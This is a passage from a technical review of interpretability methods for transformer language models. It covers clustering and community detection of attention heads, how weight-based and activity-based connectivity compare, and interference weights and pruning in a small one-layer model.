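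The study attributes the difference to the function that the MLP neurons apply. Pythia and BLOOM use GELU, a smooth function of a single input. OLMo-2 and TinyLlama use SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two read directions and multiplies the two results after passing one of them through a smooth function. The second read direction could well matter because it gives a neuron another way to select its input. But the two pairs of families also differ in other ways. For example, Pythia and BLOOM use standard layer normalisation, whereas OLMo-2 and TinyLlama use RMSNorm. Training otherwise identical models with each function would isolate the function's effect.

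Fernando and Guitchounts found a different pattern in two other models that use SwiGLU. They measured how each layer's output responds to small changes in its input, leaving out the part that the residual stream carries forward. Then they compared the 64 directions in which a layer's output responds most strongly to the 64 input directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. Their measure is the projection kernel divided by 64, so its chance level in a stream of 4,096 dimensions is 64/4,096, or about 0.016.

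OLMo 3 7B was exactly at chance before training and reached 0.060 by the end of pretraining, 3.8 times the chance level. Its values were highest in layers 6 to 14, at 0.09 to 0.15. Llama 3.1 8B ended at only 1.2 times chance. Both results are small on a scale that runs to 1, and Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that coordination between neighbouring layers is mostly weak. Their measure includes attention and depends on the text they used, so it could rise while the alignment of MLP weights declines. Still, alignment between neighbouring layers grew during training in one SwiGLU model and ended close to chance in another, which suggests that it doesn't depend only on the activation function.

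## Grouping components by hierarchical clustering and community detection

A heat map of the heads in GPT-2 small has 9,504 cells that can contain a score, so groups of heads are hard to find by eye. Hierarchical clustering finds groups by building a tree from the distances between components. Community detection divides a network into parts that have more links inside them than expected. No published study appears to have applied hierarchical clustering to writer-to-reader scores in a transformer. In the closest work, Wang sorted the heads of GPT-2 small into five communities.

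Other studies cluster heads by how similar they are. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) compared the attention distributions of BERT's heads and found that they were often similar within a layer. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) built trees of heads from the correlations between their attention profiles. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) defined composition scores but clustered heads by how an estimate of their complexity changed during training. These groups, like the layer clusters found with DOCS, contain components that resemble each other, whether or not one uses another's output.

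### Building a tree

Agglomerative clustering, the usual form of hierarchical clustering, works from the bottom up:

1. Convert every score into a distance, for example 1 minus the score, so that strongly linked components are close together.
2. Put each component in a group of its own.
3. Merge the two closest groups and record the distance at which they merged.
4. Compute the distance from the new group to every other group.
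5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only one group is left.

Step 4 needs a linkage rule, which defines the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, complete linkage uses the largest, and average linkage uses the mean over all such pairs. *Revisiting Agglomerative Clustering* (2020) notes that the choice of rule strongly affects the resulting tree.

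Five components, A to E, are enough to show why. Suppose they have these similarities:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | – | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.70 | – | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | – | 0.80 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | – |

With distance as 1 minus similarity, every rule first merges A with B at 0.10 and then D with E at 0.20. C is close to B (0.30) and D (0.40) but far from A (0.75) and E (0.70), so its place depends on the rule:

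| Linkage | Distance from C to A and B | Distance from C to D and E | Third merge | Last merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.525 | 0.55 | C with A and B at 0.525 | 0.767 |
| Complete | 0.75 | 0.70 | C with D and E at 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Single | 0.30 | 0.40 | C with A and B at 0.30 | 0.40 |

A program doesn't have to go back to the original pairs after each merge. *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (2011) describes an update formula, due to Lance and Williams, that covers all three rules. When groups $i$ and $j$ merge, their distance to another group $k$ becomes

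$$\alpha_i d_{ik} + \alpha_j d_{jk} + \beta d_{ij} + \gamma\,|d_{ik} - d_{jk}|.$$

For these rules, $\beta$ is 0. When A and B merge, both $\alpha$ values are one half, so the first two terms give the average of their distances to C, 0.525. Average linkage has $\gamma = 0$, so its result stays at 0.525. The two distances differ by 0.45, and single linkage subtracts half of this difference to get 0.30, while complete linkage adds half to get 0.75.

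Single linkage tends to form chains. By a distance of 0.40, it has joined all five components, including A and E, which are 0.90 apart. This is partly reasonable for a map of connections, since information could travel from A to E through B, C and D. But in a densely linked model, such paths soon connect nearly everything. Keeping only links above a threshold and treating each connected piece as a group gives the same groups as single linkage cut at that level. In Wang's network of selected links, 133 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are in one connected piece. Euan and colleagues similarly warn that applying a threshold to brain signals can group signals that are only weakly correlated.

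### From scores to distances

The linkage rule also limits which distances make sense. *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (2023) explains that single, complete and average linkage work with any distance, while Ward linkage, which minimizes the variance within groups, is closely tied to Euclidean distance. Distances based on connection scores may not be Euclidean. In the example, A is 0.10 from B and B is 0.30 from C, so A and C could be at most 0.40 apart in Euclidean space, but their distance is 0.75. This can easily happen with heads, because one head can feed a second and the second a third without the first feeding the third. Average linkage is therefore a safer default than Ward.

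The conversion from score to distance can also change an average-linkage tree. If the distance is the negative logarithm of the similarity instead of 1 minus the similarity, C's average distance is 0.871 to A and B and 0.857 to D and E, so C now joins D and E. Single and complete linkage depend only on the order of the distances, so any conversion that preserves the order leaves their merges unchanged.

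Composition scores between heads need rescaling before drawing the tree. Most are near 0.036, so if distance is 1 minus the score, nearly every pair is about 0.96 apart and almost all merges would appear at about the same height. The z-scores are more spread out, but they have no fixed maximum to subtract them from.

### Cutting the tree and reordering the heat map

A dendrogram, the tree of merges, shows each merge at a height equal to the distance between the groups merged. Cutting the tree at a chosen height makes each branch below the cut a separate group. The average-linkage tree in the example gives three groups when cut at 0.50 (A and B, C alone, D and E) and two when cut at 0.60. A common rule is to cut in the largest gap between merge heights. In this tree that gap lies between 0.20 and 0.525, so the rule leaves C alone. The single-linkage merges are evenly spaced at 0.10, 0.20,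 0.30 and 0.40, so there is no largest gap to cut in.

Members of a group can be farther apart than the distance at which the tree was cut. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* cuts average-linkage trees at 0.50, with distance defined as 1 minus the correlation, and notes that some pairs within a group may correlate below 0.50. In the example, a cut at 0.55 puts A and C in one group even though their similarity is only 0.25. Complete linkage keeps every pair within the cut distance, but it tends to split groups whose members are connected mainly through other members.

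To reorder the heat map, a program sorts the rows and columns in the order of the tree's branches, so that each group forms a block on the diagonal. The two branches at any merge can swap places, so a tree of five components allows 16 orders. The order A, B, C, D, E puts C next to D, with a similarity of 0.60, while C, B, A, E, D puts A next to E, with a similarity of 0.10. Neighbouring rows from different branches may therefore have low similarity.

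### One-way links and missing pairs

Standard clustering assumes that every pair of items has a distance and that this distance is the same in both directions. Attention heads meet neither assumption, because they connect only to heads in later layers. In GPT-2 small, 792 of the 10,296 pairs of heads are within a single layer and so have no connection score.

Treating these missing scores as zeros would put any two heads in the same layer at the maximum distance of 1. Complete linkage would then keep them in separate groups until the last merges, so before that no group could have more than 12 heads, one per layer. Three of the IOI circuit's induction heads (5.5, 5.8 and 5.9) are in layer 5, so they would end up in different groups. Average linkage would also tend to separate them, though less strictly. It could instead average only over pairs that can have a score, but then the distance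 between two single-head groups from the same layer would be undefined.

A deeper problem is that links between a transformer's heads have a direction and never form loops. In *Hierarchical Clustering of Asymmetric Networks*, Carlsson, Mémoli and colleagues (2016) worked out which methods are possible if two components should form a group only when each can influence the other, directly or through others. They proved that under this requirement no group can form below the distance at which the network first contains a loop, so a transformer's heads would never form a group.

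Carlsson and colleagues also considered requiring influence in only one direction. Only one method then satisfies their conditions, and it joins components through chains of links that are strong in at least one direction. For a transformer this is the same as single linkage after ignoring direction, so it also tends to join everything. Avoiding this means giving up one of their conditions or grouping heads by something other than direct influence.

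### Three ways to deal with direction

The easiest remedy is to ignore direction by *symmetrising* the matrix. If $A_{ij}$ is the score from writer $i$ to reader $j$, the new matrix is $A + A^\top$. The survey *Clustering and Community Detection in Directed Networks* (2013) warns that this can hide groups that depend on the direction of links. The loss is smaller for a transformer than for most networks, because each pair of heads has links in at most one direction. No two scores are added together, and the layer numbers still show which head is the writer. But the algorithm no longer distinguishes heads that write to many others from heads that read from many others.

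Another option is to compare components by their whole profile of links. The matrix $AA^\top$ measures how far two heads write to the same readers, and $A^\top A$ measures how far they read from the same writers. The survey describes clustering by the sum

$$AA^\top + A^\top A.$$

Suppose heads 1 and 2 in an early layer both feed heads 3 and 4 in a later layer, and there are no other links. The symmetrised network contains all four links, so the four heads form one connected group. In the profile matrix, heads 1 and 2 are similar because both feed 3 and 4, and heads 3 and 4 are similar because both read from 1 and 2. The early heads have nothing in common with the later ones, so the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Symmetrising is better for finding a circuit, whose members feed one another, while profiles are better for finding heads with the same role, such as the S-inhibition heads. Profiles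 also allow two heads from the same layer to form a group. But because profiles measure similarity, a group in a tree built from them is not a set of heads that exchange information.

Profiles partly measure depth as well. A head in layer 2 has 108 possible readers and 24 possible writers, while a head in layer 9 has 24 possible readers and 108 possible writers. They have only 24 possible readers and 24 possible writers in common, so they look different even if they treat these shared partners in the same way. Heads with many links are another difficulty, because they have partners in common with almost everyone. A version described in *Lead-lag detection and network clustering for multivariate time series* (2022) reduces their influence:

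$$D_o^{-1/2} A D_i^{-1/2} A^\top D_o^{-1/2} + D_i^{-1/2} A^\top D_o^{-1/2} A D_i^{-1/2},$$

where the diagonal matrices $D_o$ and $D_i$ contain each component's total outgoing and incoming link strength. Sharing a reader that nearly every head writes to then counts for less than sharing a reader with few writers. This would be useful in GPT-2 small, where many heads in layers 0 and 1 write to a large number of readers.

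Co-clustering keeps the two kinds of profile separate, so each component gets one group label as a sender and another as a receiver. Rohe, Qin and Yu (2015) developed a co-clustering algorithm called Di-Sim in *Co-clustering for directed graphs*. It divides each link by the square roots of the sender's number of outgoing links and the receiver's number of incoming links, after adding a constant to both numbers so that poorly connected components don't distort the result. It then computes the singular vectors of the resulting matrix, where the left ones describe sending patterns and the right ones describe receiving patterns, and clusters each set separately with k-means. *Spectral clustering algorithms for the detection of clusters* (2018) notes that clustering by singular vectors is closely related to clustering by shared links.

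Rohe and colleagues used Di-Sim on emails among 154 employees of the energy company Enron to look for people who received information from one part of the company and passed it to another. They found two clear outliers, the company's director for regulatory and government affairs and an energy trader. Symmetrising would have hidden the difference between sending and receiving. In a transformer, the same analysis could look for relays such as head 4.7, which may read from one group of heads and write to another. It would reveal little about the first and last layers, since heads in layer 0 cannot read from other heads and heads in the last layer cannot write to any.

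All three approaches must also handle query, key and value links. Taking the highest of the three z-scores shows whether any strong link exists, but not which kind. A profile can instead list the three types separately, so a head that feeds another's keys counts as different from one that feeds its values. Building a separate tree for each type is simplest, but it would split a circuit such as IOI that uses all three.

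### Modularity and the Louvain algorithm

Community detection starts from a network instead of a table of distances. The usual measure of a division into communities is modularity, which compares the links inside communities with the number expected if links were random. For link weights $w_{ij}$,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2W}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2W}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j).$$

Here $k_i$ is the total weight of component $i$'s links, $W$ is the total weight of all links, and $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The term $k_i k_j/2W$ is the weight expected between two components if every component kept its total link weight but its links went to random partners. The resolution $\gamma$ is normally 1, and larger values produce more, smaller communities.

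The Louvain algorithm looks for a division with high modularity. It starts with every component in its own community, then moves each component in turn to the neighbouring community that increases modularity most. When no move increases modularity, it treats each community as a single component and repeats the process. The order in which it visits the components can affect the result, so different random seeds may give different communities.

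In the five-component example, with similarities as link weights, the division into A and B versus C, D and E has a modularity of 0.122. Moving C to the group with A and B gives 0.121. The near tie shows that C belongs to both groups about equally, which can't be seen from either division alone. With $\gamma = 0.5$, putting all five components in one group gives the highest modularity, and with $\gamma = 2$, putting C in its own group does.

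The choice of resolution $\gamma$ therefore matters. Li and colleagues, who apply Louvain to the activity of heads rather than their weights, try 16 values between 0.5 and 2 and keep the division with the highest $Q$. But raising $\gamma$ always lowers $Q$ for a given division, so this rule favours the lowest value and the largest communities. It would be better to report results at several resolutions and look for groups that appear in most of them.

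Modularity also suits transformers poorly because its random model predicts some links between heads in the same layer, where none are possible. Putting two such heads in one community therefore lowers modularity unless they share enough partners to make up for it. The survey of directed networks gives a version that replaces $k_i k_j/2W$ with the product of the sender's outgoing link weight and the receiver's incoming link weight, divided by the total link weight in the network. This version correctly predicts no links into layer 0 or out of the last layer, but it still predicts links between heads in the same middle layer. An accurate baseline would have to include the order of the layers.

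### The five communities in GPT-2 small

Wang built the network for GPT-2 small from the 1,051 links that stood out from others of the same type and length. Two heads are connected if at least one of the three types of link between them stood out, and the connection's weight is the number of types that did, from 1 to 3. The connections don't record the direction of the links or the strength of their scores. The Louvain algorithm, at a resolution of 1, divided the 133 heads in the large connected piece into communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. The other 11 heads are in no community.

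The community of 30 contains all five heads that Wang identified as induction heads from their behaviour. It also contains the previous-token head 4.11 and the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 from the IOI circuit, but not the third name mover, 10.0.

If heads were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, five given heads would all land in the same community about once in 440 tries. The grouping of the induction heads is therefore unlikely to be chance, although heads at similar depths can also end up together because they have similar possible partners. The name movers add little evidence, since at least two of the three would land in the community of 30 by chance about 13% of the time.

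Larger models show the same pattern. In GPT-2 medium, one community of 47 heads out of 384 contains the five heads with the strongest induction behaviour. In GPT-2 large, a community of 184 heads out of 720 contains four of the top five. The second result is less specific, because that community includes about a quarter of the model's heads.

Each of the five communities in GPT-2 small spans at least eight of the twelve layers. Wang calls them vertical, in contrast to groups that stay within a layer. In the BERT clusters, heads in the same layer were often close together. Much of this difference follows from the method, because a community confined to a few layers would have few possible links. Also, 19 heads picked at random from GPT-2 small would come from about ten layers on average. The span of the communities is therefore weak evidence that training organises heads into vertical groups.

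### Testing whether the groups are real

*Revisiting Agglomerative Clustering* shows a complete dendrogram built from points scattered uniformly in a circle, which have no groups. A tree or a set of communities is therefore only a starting point, and several checks can help show whether it reflects anything in the model.

**Cophenetic correlation** measures how well a tree preserves the original distances. It is the correlation between those distances and the cophenetic distances, where the cophenetic distance between two components is the height at which the tree first joins them. In the example, the correlations are 0.82 for average, 0.80 for complete and 0.81 for single linkage, so they barely distinguish between trees that treat C very differently. The same measure can compare two trees. The average and complete trees in the example correlate at 0.85 although they disagree about C, so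 a high value can hide a difference in the component a researcher cares about. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, clustered twelve methods of tracing a model's output to its training data, using average linkage with 1 minus the score as the distance, and used cophenetic correlation to check how stable the trees were across models and tasks.

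The silhouette score measures the **separation** of each component by comparing its average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1. When C is grouped with A and B, its silhouette is $(0.55 - 0.525)/0.55 \approx 0.05$, so it fits there only slightly better than with D and E. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) used this score to test clusters of heads in vision transformers, which process images. It tried between 2 and 10 clusters and found only weak separation, with no number clearly better than the others. The paper treats the clusters as tendencies rather than sharply defined groups.

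**Repeated runs** show how much the result depends on the procedure's randomness. Wang ran Louvain with ten seeds. Nine runs gave five communities and one gave six. Agreement between the first run and the others averaged 0.84 on the adjusted Rand index, with a low of 0.67. The index is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The five induction heads and the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 were together in all ten runs, so this grouping is more stable than the exact boundaries.

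However, these runs all used the same network, so changing the seed didn't test whether the network itself is reliable. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) ran a stronger test when it clustered the 384 heads of a BERT model by how far away they attend. It fitted the clusters ten times on random halves of the data, and more than 95% of heads were stably clustered. With weights, there is no sample of texts to split, but one could change the cutoff for links, replace the composition score with the projection kernel, or compare models trained from different random starting points.

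**Randomised graphs** test whether the communities are stronger than chance would produce. A program repeatedly picks two links in the real network and swaps their end points, so that each head keeps its number of links but connects to different heads. It then runs Louvain on many such networks and compares their modularity with that of the original. Li and colleagues include this test in their methods for networks of head activity. For writer-to-reader links, the program should also reject any swap that would connect two heads in the same layer or make a later head feed an earlier one.

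Wang gives no such baseline for the five communities, and their modularity of 0.283 is not obviously high. Louvain searches for the division with the highest modularity, so it finds positive modularity even in random networks. In an approximation from statistical physics, the highest modularity of a random network with $N$ components is about $0.97\sqrt{(1-p)/(pN)}$, where $p$ is the probability of a link between any two. With 133 heads and 717 connected pairs, $p$ is about 0.082 and the result is 0.28, almost the same as Wang's figure. The approximation ignores link weights, the order of the layers and the large differences in how many links each head has, so it can't replace a proper test. But it means the modularity alone is no evidence of communities. The agreement between seeds is better evidence, because random networks usually have many different divisions with nearly the same modularity.

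### Clusters of neurons compared with random groups

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether groups of neurons have distinct effects on what a network does. They studied several image classifiers, none of them transformers, and linked neurons either by the absolute size of the weights between them or by how strongly their activity correlated. They clustered the whole network or one layer at a time, then compared each group of neurons within a layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

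The researchers measured a group's importance by removing it and recording how much accuracy the network lost. They found more unusually important groups than chance would produce, but the average group was not always more important than a random one. In VGG-16, a large image classifier, removing a group found from the weights of the whole network reduced accuracy roughly one and a half times as much as removing a random group. In a smaller network of the same kind, it reduced accuracy only about half as much as removing a random group on average, even though some groups were unusually important.

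They also measured "coherence", or how consistently a group's neurons respond to the same features of an image. For each group they generated an image that excited its neurons as strongly as possible, and clustered groups usually responded more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs. But the clustered groups did not specialise in particular classes of image. Removing a clustered group generally affected the classes more evenly than removing a random one. Clusters based on weights did about as well as those based on activity, which is encouraging for maps that use weights alone.

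The comparison with random groups would carry over well to transformers, but the networks would need to be built differently. Weights in the classifiers directly connect neurons in neighbouring layers, whereas the links in a transformer would have to come from virtual weights and could span any number of layers. A fair control for a community of heads would also need to match the community's number of heads in each layer, as Wang's controls did when ablating the community that contains the induction heads.

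## What the weights permit and what the model uses

A high connection score means that a later component could read what an earlier one writes. Whether it does also depends on the text. The earlier component has to write something in the directions the later one reads. If the link runs through a head's keys or values, the head also has to attend to the position that holds this output, or at least compute an attention score for it. The result still has to matter once everything else in the residual stream is added. For example, a head that copies names could score highly with a dozen later heads and still write almost nothing for them to read when the model processes computer code.

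Neuroscientists similarly distinguish structural connectivity, the nerve fibres between brain regions, from functional connectivity, how closely the regions' activity rises and falls together. Li and colleagues borrow both terms for attention heads, without claiming that transformers work like brains. They define structural connectivity as the size of the virtual weights between two heads, summed over query, key and value links, and describe it as "potential rather than realized communication". They measure functional connectivity by running the model.

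### Measuring which heads are active together

When head $i$ processes token $t$, it adds a vector $o_i(t)$ to the residual stream. The study uses the length of this vector, $x_i(t) = \|o_i(t)\|$, as the head's activity. It records this length for each head at every token of a sample from the Pile, a large public text collection. The sample has 100,000 tokens for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and about 50,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. The functional connectivity of two heads is the correlation between their series of lengths.

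This simple measure leaves out two things that matter for information flow, the direction of each head's output and the links between different positions. Two heads that write strongly at the same tokens will correlate even if they write completely different information. The measure also compares heads only at the same token, which suits query links, where the writer's output enters the reader's query at the same position, but key and value links usually connect different positions. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head writes at the token after the first A, and the induction head writes at the second A, perhaps hundreds of tokens later. The induction head depends on the previous-token head, but their activity need not rise together at any token.

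### Correlation from shared input

The opposite error, inferring from correlated activity that one component feeds another, is more common. Two heads in the same layer work in parallel, so neither can feed the other, but both read the same residual stream. If both write larger outputs when the stream vector is long, their activity will correlate.

Suppose each head's activity is the length of the stream plus an independent fluctuation of its own, with equal variance. The two heads then have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.71 with the stream's length. Li and colleagues remove this kind of effect by fitting each head's activity to the stream's length $r(t)$, subtracting the fitted part and correlating what is left. The result is a partial correlation:

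$$\rho_{12\cdot r} = \frac{\rho_{12} - \rho_{1r}\,\rho_{2r}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{1r}^2)(1-\rho_{2r}^2)}}.$$

In the example this is $(0.5 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0$, which is correct, since the heads have nothing in common except the stream's length.

The correction works only for causes that the stream's length captures, and this one number per token cannot capture everything that two heads read from a vector of 768 numbers. If both heads also write more at punctuation marks, and this adds as much variance again, their correlation rises to 0.67 and each head's correlation with the stream's length falls to 0.58. The partial correlation is then $(0.67 - 0.33)/0.67 = 0.5$.

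Real models behave like the second example. After the correction, correlations within layers remain strong in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and form visible bands in Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues attribute them to the shared stream. Heads in the same layer serve as a control, because any correlation between them must have some cause other than a direct link. A similar correlation between heads in different layers is therefore weak evidence that one feeds the other.

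In Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the corrected correlation between heads of the same layer was 0.360 within the groups of four that share key and value matrices and 0.176 between groups. Some of the clearest functional links are therefore between heads that cannot exchange information within the layer.

Li and colleagues predicted this difference before collecting data from the model, and they treat it as a test of their method. The shared matrices make the outcome likely but don't guarantee it. The four heads in a group average the same set of values, so their results are similar if they attend to similar positions. But each head has its own query and output matrices, so the heads' activity could have differed. The structural version of the test is weaker, since the shared matrices almost guarantee its result for key and value links.

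They also ran the Louvain algorithm on the corrected correlations. On average, 79.5% of the heads in a group landed in the same community, compared with 68.5% when the heads were shuffled within each layer. This 11-point difference is modest, but it is far larger than chance would produce, since the standard deviation across shuffles was 0.7 points. The method detects a known architectural feature through shared input.

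### How closely the two maps agree

To compare the structural and functional maps, Li and colleagues took all pairs of heads in different layers and computed the correlation between the two scores. A value of 1 would mean that activity follows the weights exactly, and 0 would mean that the weights give no linear indication of which heads are active together. They repeated the calculation for the early, middle and late thirds of each model:

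| Model | All pairs | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.075 | 0.173 | 0.104 | 0.011 |
| GPT-2 small | −0.03 | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | −0.07 |

Over all pairs, the maps are almost unrelated. Even at the highest correlation, 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia-160M, one map accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. The match weakens with depth in Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-160M, but in GPT-2 small it is best in the middle and late layers. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers and heads, so size alone can't explain the difference between them.

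GPT-2 small has a correlation of 0.20 in two of its thirds but −0.03 overall. If both heads of a pair must lie in the same third, the three thirds together cover only 18 of the 66 pairs of layers, and the overall figure mostly reflects heads that are further apart. Changes with depth can also hide a relationship. The structural scores grow with the norms of the heads' matrices, which vary with depth in GPT-2 small, so differences between early and late layers could obscure any agreement about which particular heads are linked.

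For the same reason, the near-zero figures don't prove that weights are a poor guide to activity. A fairer test would repeat the comparison with composition scores or z-scores, and would measure the reader's activity at the positions that attend to the writer's output. But the figures do show that this structural map can't be used to predict which heads will be active together.

An untrained copy of GPT-2 small served as a control. The largest structural score in the trained model was about 100,000 times that in the untrained one. Most of this difference comes from larger weights. A composition score is about 0.036 at chance and can't exceed 1, so better alignment could account for a factor of 28 at most.

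### Activity clusters and the IOI circuit

Li and colleagues also tested whether heads that are active together have similar roles. They applied Louvain to the functional map of GPT-2 small, then checked how the 26 heads of the IOI circuit were distributed among the resulting communities. The text came from the Pile and was unrelated to the IOI task.

Two measures show how well the communities match the heads' classes in the circuit. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 if a head's community gives no information about its class and 1 if communities and classes coincide. Purity is the share of the 26 heads that are in the most common community for their class.

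| Grouping of the 26 heads | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, uncorrected | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Activity, corrected for the stream's length | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Same method, random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Same communities, class labels shuffled | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The trained model does much better than the one with random weights. The shuffled labels are a stricter comparison because small classes produce some agreement by chance. The trained model's advantage in this comparison is also unlikely to be chance (all $p \leq 0.006$).

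However, neither comparison accounts for depth, and the classes of this circuit are almost sorted by layer. Duplicate-token heads are in layers 0 to 3, induction heads in layers 5 and 6, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, and all the name movers in layers 9 to 11. Cutting the model into three blocks of four layers, without looking at weights or activity, gives an NMI of 0.57 and a purity of 0.88. Cutting it in half gives an NMI of 0.43 and a purity of 0.96. Both groupings match the circuit better than the activity clusters do.

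Since heads in the same layer have correlated activity, the clusters probably follow depth to some extent, which could explain much of their agreement with the circuit. A more convincing test would shuffle labels only among heads at similar depths, or check whether the clusters separate the three name movers from the eight backup name movers in the same layers. Li and colleagues present the clusters as a way to choose circuits for causal tests, but there is little evidence so far to support that use.

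### Neurons with strong links

Weights and activity agree better for neurons. Wang measured how the activity of neuron pairs in GPT-2 small correlates on ordinary text when one neuron's write direction and the other's read direction have a cosine of at least 0.5. The median absolute correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

This is consistent with the near-zero results for heads. Wang looked only at the 2,066 most extreme pairs among 623 million, while Li and colleagues averaged over every pair of heads. A neuron's activity also shows exactly how much it writes and in which direction, while the length of a head's output gives much less information.

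The comparison shows that strongly linked neurons are not dormant, as Wang puts it. It is weaker evidence that the link causes the correlation. For example, a neuron might detect a pattern along some direction and write back along the same direction, strengthening the pattern. A later neuron that reads this direction has a cosine of 1 with the first neuron's output. The two will be active together even if the first neuron's contribution is negligible, because both detect the same pattern in the stream. Random pairs don't control for this, but pairs of neurons with equally similar read directions and no strong link would.

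If the links carry information, the correlation should tend to have the same sign as the cosine. The reported figures are absolute values, so they can't show whether it does. Wang states that the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic" and leaves measuring actual traffic to methods that use activations.

### Why some large weights do nothing useful

Some strong links in the weights are by-products of a crowded residual stream. Models seem to represent many more features of text than the stream has dimensions by giving the features directions that are only roughly perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition, and it limits which virtual weights a model can have.

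Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and a model needs three separate links: token A should promote output a, B should promote b, and C should promote c, with no effect on the other outputs. The ideal table of virtual weights has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That table has rank 3, and anything that passes through a two-dimensional stream has rank 2 at most. The model's best option is to spread the three directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart, which gives

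$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The six weights of −0.5 serve no purpose, but the model could not have the three useful weights without them. Such weights do little damage if the components they link are never relevant at the same time, so training does little to remove them. They are called interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

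In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. Anthropic's interpretability team had already noticed that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku link features that are never active together in millions of tokens, but had no further evidence that these weights were interference.

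They trained a one-layer model small enough to examine exhaustively, with four attention heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no layer normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP using 4,096 features, each intended to respond to one recognisable thing. Then they wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits. The original model has 2.9 million parameters, and the expanded version has about 331 million.

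In one example, the model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight therefore can't reflect anything the model learned about what follows "IN". If training could have set each virtual weight separately, nothing in the training data would have favored making this one large.

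### Measuring effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight $w$ that acts directly on the logit of a token, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p(1-p)\right],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source, $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. A weight therefore scores highly only if its source is active at moments when its target is a realistic possibility. With $s = 1$, a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.02, a hundred times as much, although the weight is only a quarter of the size.

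Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so positive helpfulness means that the weight improves predictions. The weight from "IN" to "utions" can only increase the loss. Since "utions" is never the correct token after "IN", removing the weight changes the loss by $\log(1 - p(1 - e^{-w}))$ each time, which is always negative for a positive $w$. The harm is very small because other paths push the probability $p$ of "utions" down to almost nothing.

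Most weights are harder to classify because they help on some tokens and hurt on others. The researchers used up to a billion tokens to establish the sign of a weight's average effect, so they needed effectiveness, which takes much less compute.

The weight towards "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, followed by other sensible capitalised continuations. Size was misleading here, but not for a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights were among the most helpful. Those weights promoted Chinese punctuation and the beginnings of Chinese characters.

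Another feature, which responds to line breaks in computer code, shows how large weights can cancel out. Its largest positive inputs came from token positions, which reached it both directly and through attention. These two contributions almost exactly offset each other, leaving a nearly constant background. Anyone who examined them separately would have seen strong links and wrongly concluded that the feature detects position in the text. It depended instead on attention to earlier code, combined with negative weights that kept it from responding to other kinds of blank space.

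For the weights from "IN", the median size was about a third of the maximum, so a heat map coloured by size would show many visible entries. The median effectiveness was 10,000 times smaller than the maximum, so the same map coloured by effectiveness would be almost empty.

### What pruning showed

The researchers then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

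| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average, and 0.07 means about 7% less. Removing weights in order of size increased the loss more at every level. So a large majority of the virtual weights in this model contribute almost nothing, and a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is one of them.

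Removing 85% of the weights still leaves about 50 million, which is too many to read and 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average. Keeping 99% of the total benefit in that sample would require 13.6% of the weights, and keeping 90% would require 2.4%. The researchers think that better units than tokens and transcoder features might give a sparser picture, but they doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would.

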